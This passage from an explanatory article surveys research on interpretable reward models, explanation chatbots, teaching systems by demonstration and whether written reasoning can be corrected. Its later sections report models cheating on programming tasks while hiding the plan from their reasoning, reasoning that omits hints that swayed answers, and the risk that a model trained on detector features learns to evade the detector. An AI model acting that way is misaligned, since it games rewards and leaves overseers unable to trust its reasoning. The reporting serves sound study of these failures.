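| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

LMArena's visitors often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, whereas HH-RLHF's annotators preferred refusals. Many developers mix such data sets and may therefore be training a model on contradictory preferences.

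In the sustainability result, annotators seem to have rejected the answers because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could learn a shortcut from these rejections and mark the topic down everywhere, including in answers to questions about sustainability.

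A description in plain words lets developers correct many examples at once. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 8.9% of test cases, where guessing would give 25%. Training on the altered data raised this to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other skills tested. This is evidence that a correction made without a saliency map changed the model's behaviour.

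But the people who made those 1,000 choices didn't ask for the correction. Developers overruled them, with good reason when the requests were toxic. The same tool would let a company erase any preference it finds inconvenient. Movva and colleagues also show a gentler use, in which each person's own choices adjust one harmless feature, such as whether responses use paragraphs or bullet points.

The features capture only part of what drives people's choices. On average, predicting choices from them gave 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. When annotators had written down their reasons, 60.4% of these matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The features are also correlations in the data, so they indicate what a model might learn, and finding out what it did learn still requires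 testing the model.

### Rewards from inside the model

Sparse autoencoders can also be trained on a language model's internal activity. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from features found by such autoencoders. For a test of truthfulness, the features it selected in Google's Gemma 2 model included one for negation or disagreement and one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports features that rise with human approval, including one for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

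If a reward is a weighted sum of such features, a person who thinks one of them counts too much can lower its weight, much as the office worker dragged a bar in EluciDebug. But she would have to trust the feature's name, and in the second paper a language model generated the names from texts that activated each feature.

Researchers can also use the features to train the language model directly. *Features as Rewards*, published by Goodfire in February 2026, used internal signs of doubtful claims to reward a Gemma 3 model for correcting itself. The trained model, running alongside the detector that flagged such claims, was 58% less likely to make things up.

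Researchers disagree about whether it is wise to use a model's internal features as a training signal. A feature that tracks falsehood is useful evidence because nobody has trained the model to produce a favorable reading. Once the reward depends on that reading, the model can score better either by making fewer false claims or by representing them in a way that the detector misses. Penalties on saliency maps had the same weakness.

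Supporters can answer that developers could read the feature from a frozen copy of the original model, so that the model in training can't alter the detector. The model could still learn phrasings that the frozen copy misclassifies as true, so developers would need to check the claims independently. They could also reserve some features for inspection only and keep them out of training. If independent checks found fewer false claims, that would show that the training worked, but not that the rewarded feature is still a reliable warning sign.

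### Reading too much into an explanation

Language models can also explain other models in conversation, which should suit people who don't know which type of explanation they need. However, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) found that people often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. The model being explained was a small neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit.

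In interviews with nine people, one participant saw that three features had lowered an applicant's score and concluded that their values were too low. But a feature attribution shows only how much a feature contributes at its current value, and raising that value might lower the score further. Someone who misread an attribution this way would also ask for the wrong correction.

Giving people more explanations did not reliably help. When participants saw three explanations side by side, they often stayed with their favourite and took any apparent agreement as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation also left many misreadings uncorrected, because it never told people what was wrong with their first conclusion.

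The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that uses a language model to interpret a user's question, then checks the question against a prepared description of what the current explanation can support. If that explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user and shows one that can. Separate programs calculate the explanations, so the language model has less opportunity to invent them.

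Xuan and colleagues tested it with 316 people. Some saw feature attributions, and others saw curves showing how an applicant's score would change as one feature varied. Everyone then answered questions without the chatbot and could reply "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised a question that the explanation couldn't answer.

| | Explanation only | Chatbot that points out limits | Full Explanation Navigator |
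|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The Navigator's users also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, which suggests that they weren't simply choosing "cannot tell" more often after hearing about limits throughout the practice phase. Both chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, while the group with only the explanation spent ten. The extra time may explain some of the chatbot groups' improvement over that group, but it can't explain the difference between the two chatbots.

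Even with the full system, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. They also could not change the credit model, so they were still the only ones learning from the conversation.

### Teaching and correcting in the same medium

*Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns as well. Twenty experienced football players wore a headset that placed virtual players on a real lawn, and each taught the system a tactic, such as luring a defender away from a teammate. They acted out and narrated the move, and a model that handles both text and images turned the recording into a program.

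To explain what it had learned, the system had an avatar perform the tactic and give reasons aloud. It also drew the program as a flow chart. The player could pause the avatar, mark a spot on the field and say, for instance, that it should move further to the side. The model then revised the program. Teaching, explanation and correction all happened through movement and speech, and nobody had to read code.

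The first programs averaged 70% for correct play and 77% for how completely the flow chart matched the player's own. Most players then gave one round of feedback. Among those with room to improve, completeness rose by 16.7 points (p = 0.03) and correctness by 6.9 points, though the gain in correctness could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Seven of the 20 improved on neither measure.

Some of these failures came from gaps in the shared vocabulary. Two players wanted curved runs, but the system had no command for them. In four cases the program got stuck waiting for a condition that was never met, and the avatar couldn't tell the player which condition it was. Another player ended her feedback with "Okay, we can stop here," and the model treated this as part of the tactic and cut the program short.

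The players expressed corrections well, and nearly all found the system easy to teach. The study doesn't show that using one medium was the reason, because no group typed the same corrections or recorded a new demonstration instead. The players themselves also scored the programs, and they knew which version included their feedback.

### Can written reasoning bear corrections?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives the office worker an explanation she can read and correct in plain English. If the chatbot writes that it filed a message under "work" because Bob sent it, she can tell it to ignore the sender. Whether that correction helps depends on whether the sender was actually the reason the chatbot filed the message there.

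Wang and colleagues' figures on flawed critiques concern whether the model's stated reasons were good, not whether those reasons influenced its answer. A model can faithfully report a bad reason, or give a good one that played no part in its answer. To test faithfulness, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old, and hints are a special case. Still, a person who corrected only the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

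Models also increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

Training a model on corrections to its reasoning can make its faults harder to detect without removing them. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating at a significant rate but learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning. Researchers had already produced this kind of cosmetic correction with saliency maps.

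Changing a model's written reasoning can still change its answer, because the model reads its own earlier words as it continues. In 2023, Anthropic researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and let the models continue. How often the final answer changed varied widely from task to task. A correction in the middle of a conversation can therefore work for one problem and have no effect on the next, and the person finds out only by looking at the answer.

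The worker can check the model as she checked her old filter, by changing the sender's name on a few messages. She can also comment on the draft without considering the model's reasons, as CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators did. If she says the starting time is wrong, her comment is useful regardless of why the model wrote that time.

For sorting mail, her third option is to have the chatbot write down its sorting rule and have ordinary software apply it. Deleting "if Bob sent it" from the rule is then certain to change how the software sorts. Kim and colleagues' players likewise corrected the program that controlled the avatar. This approach works for tasks that people can put into rules, but not for drafting a friendly reply.
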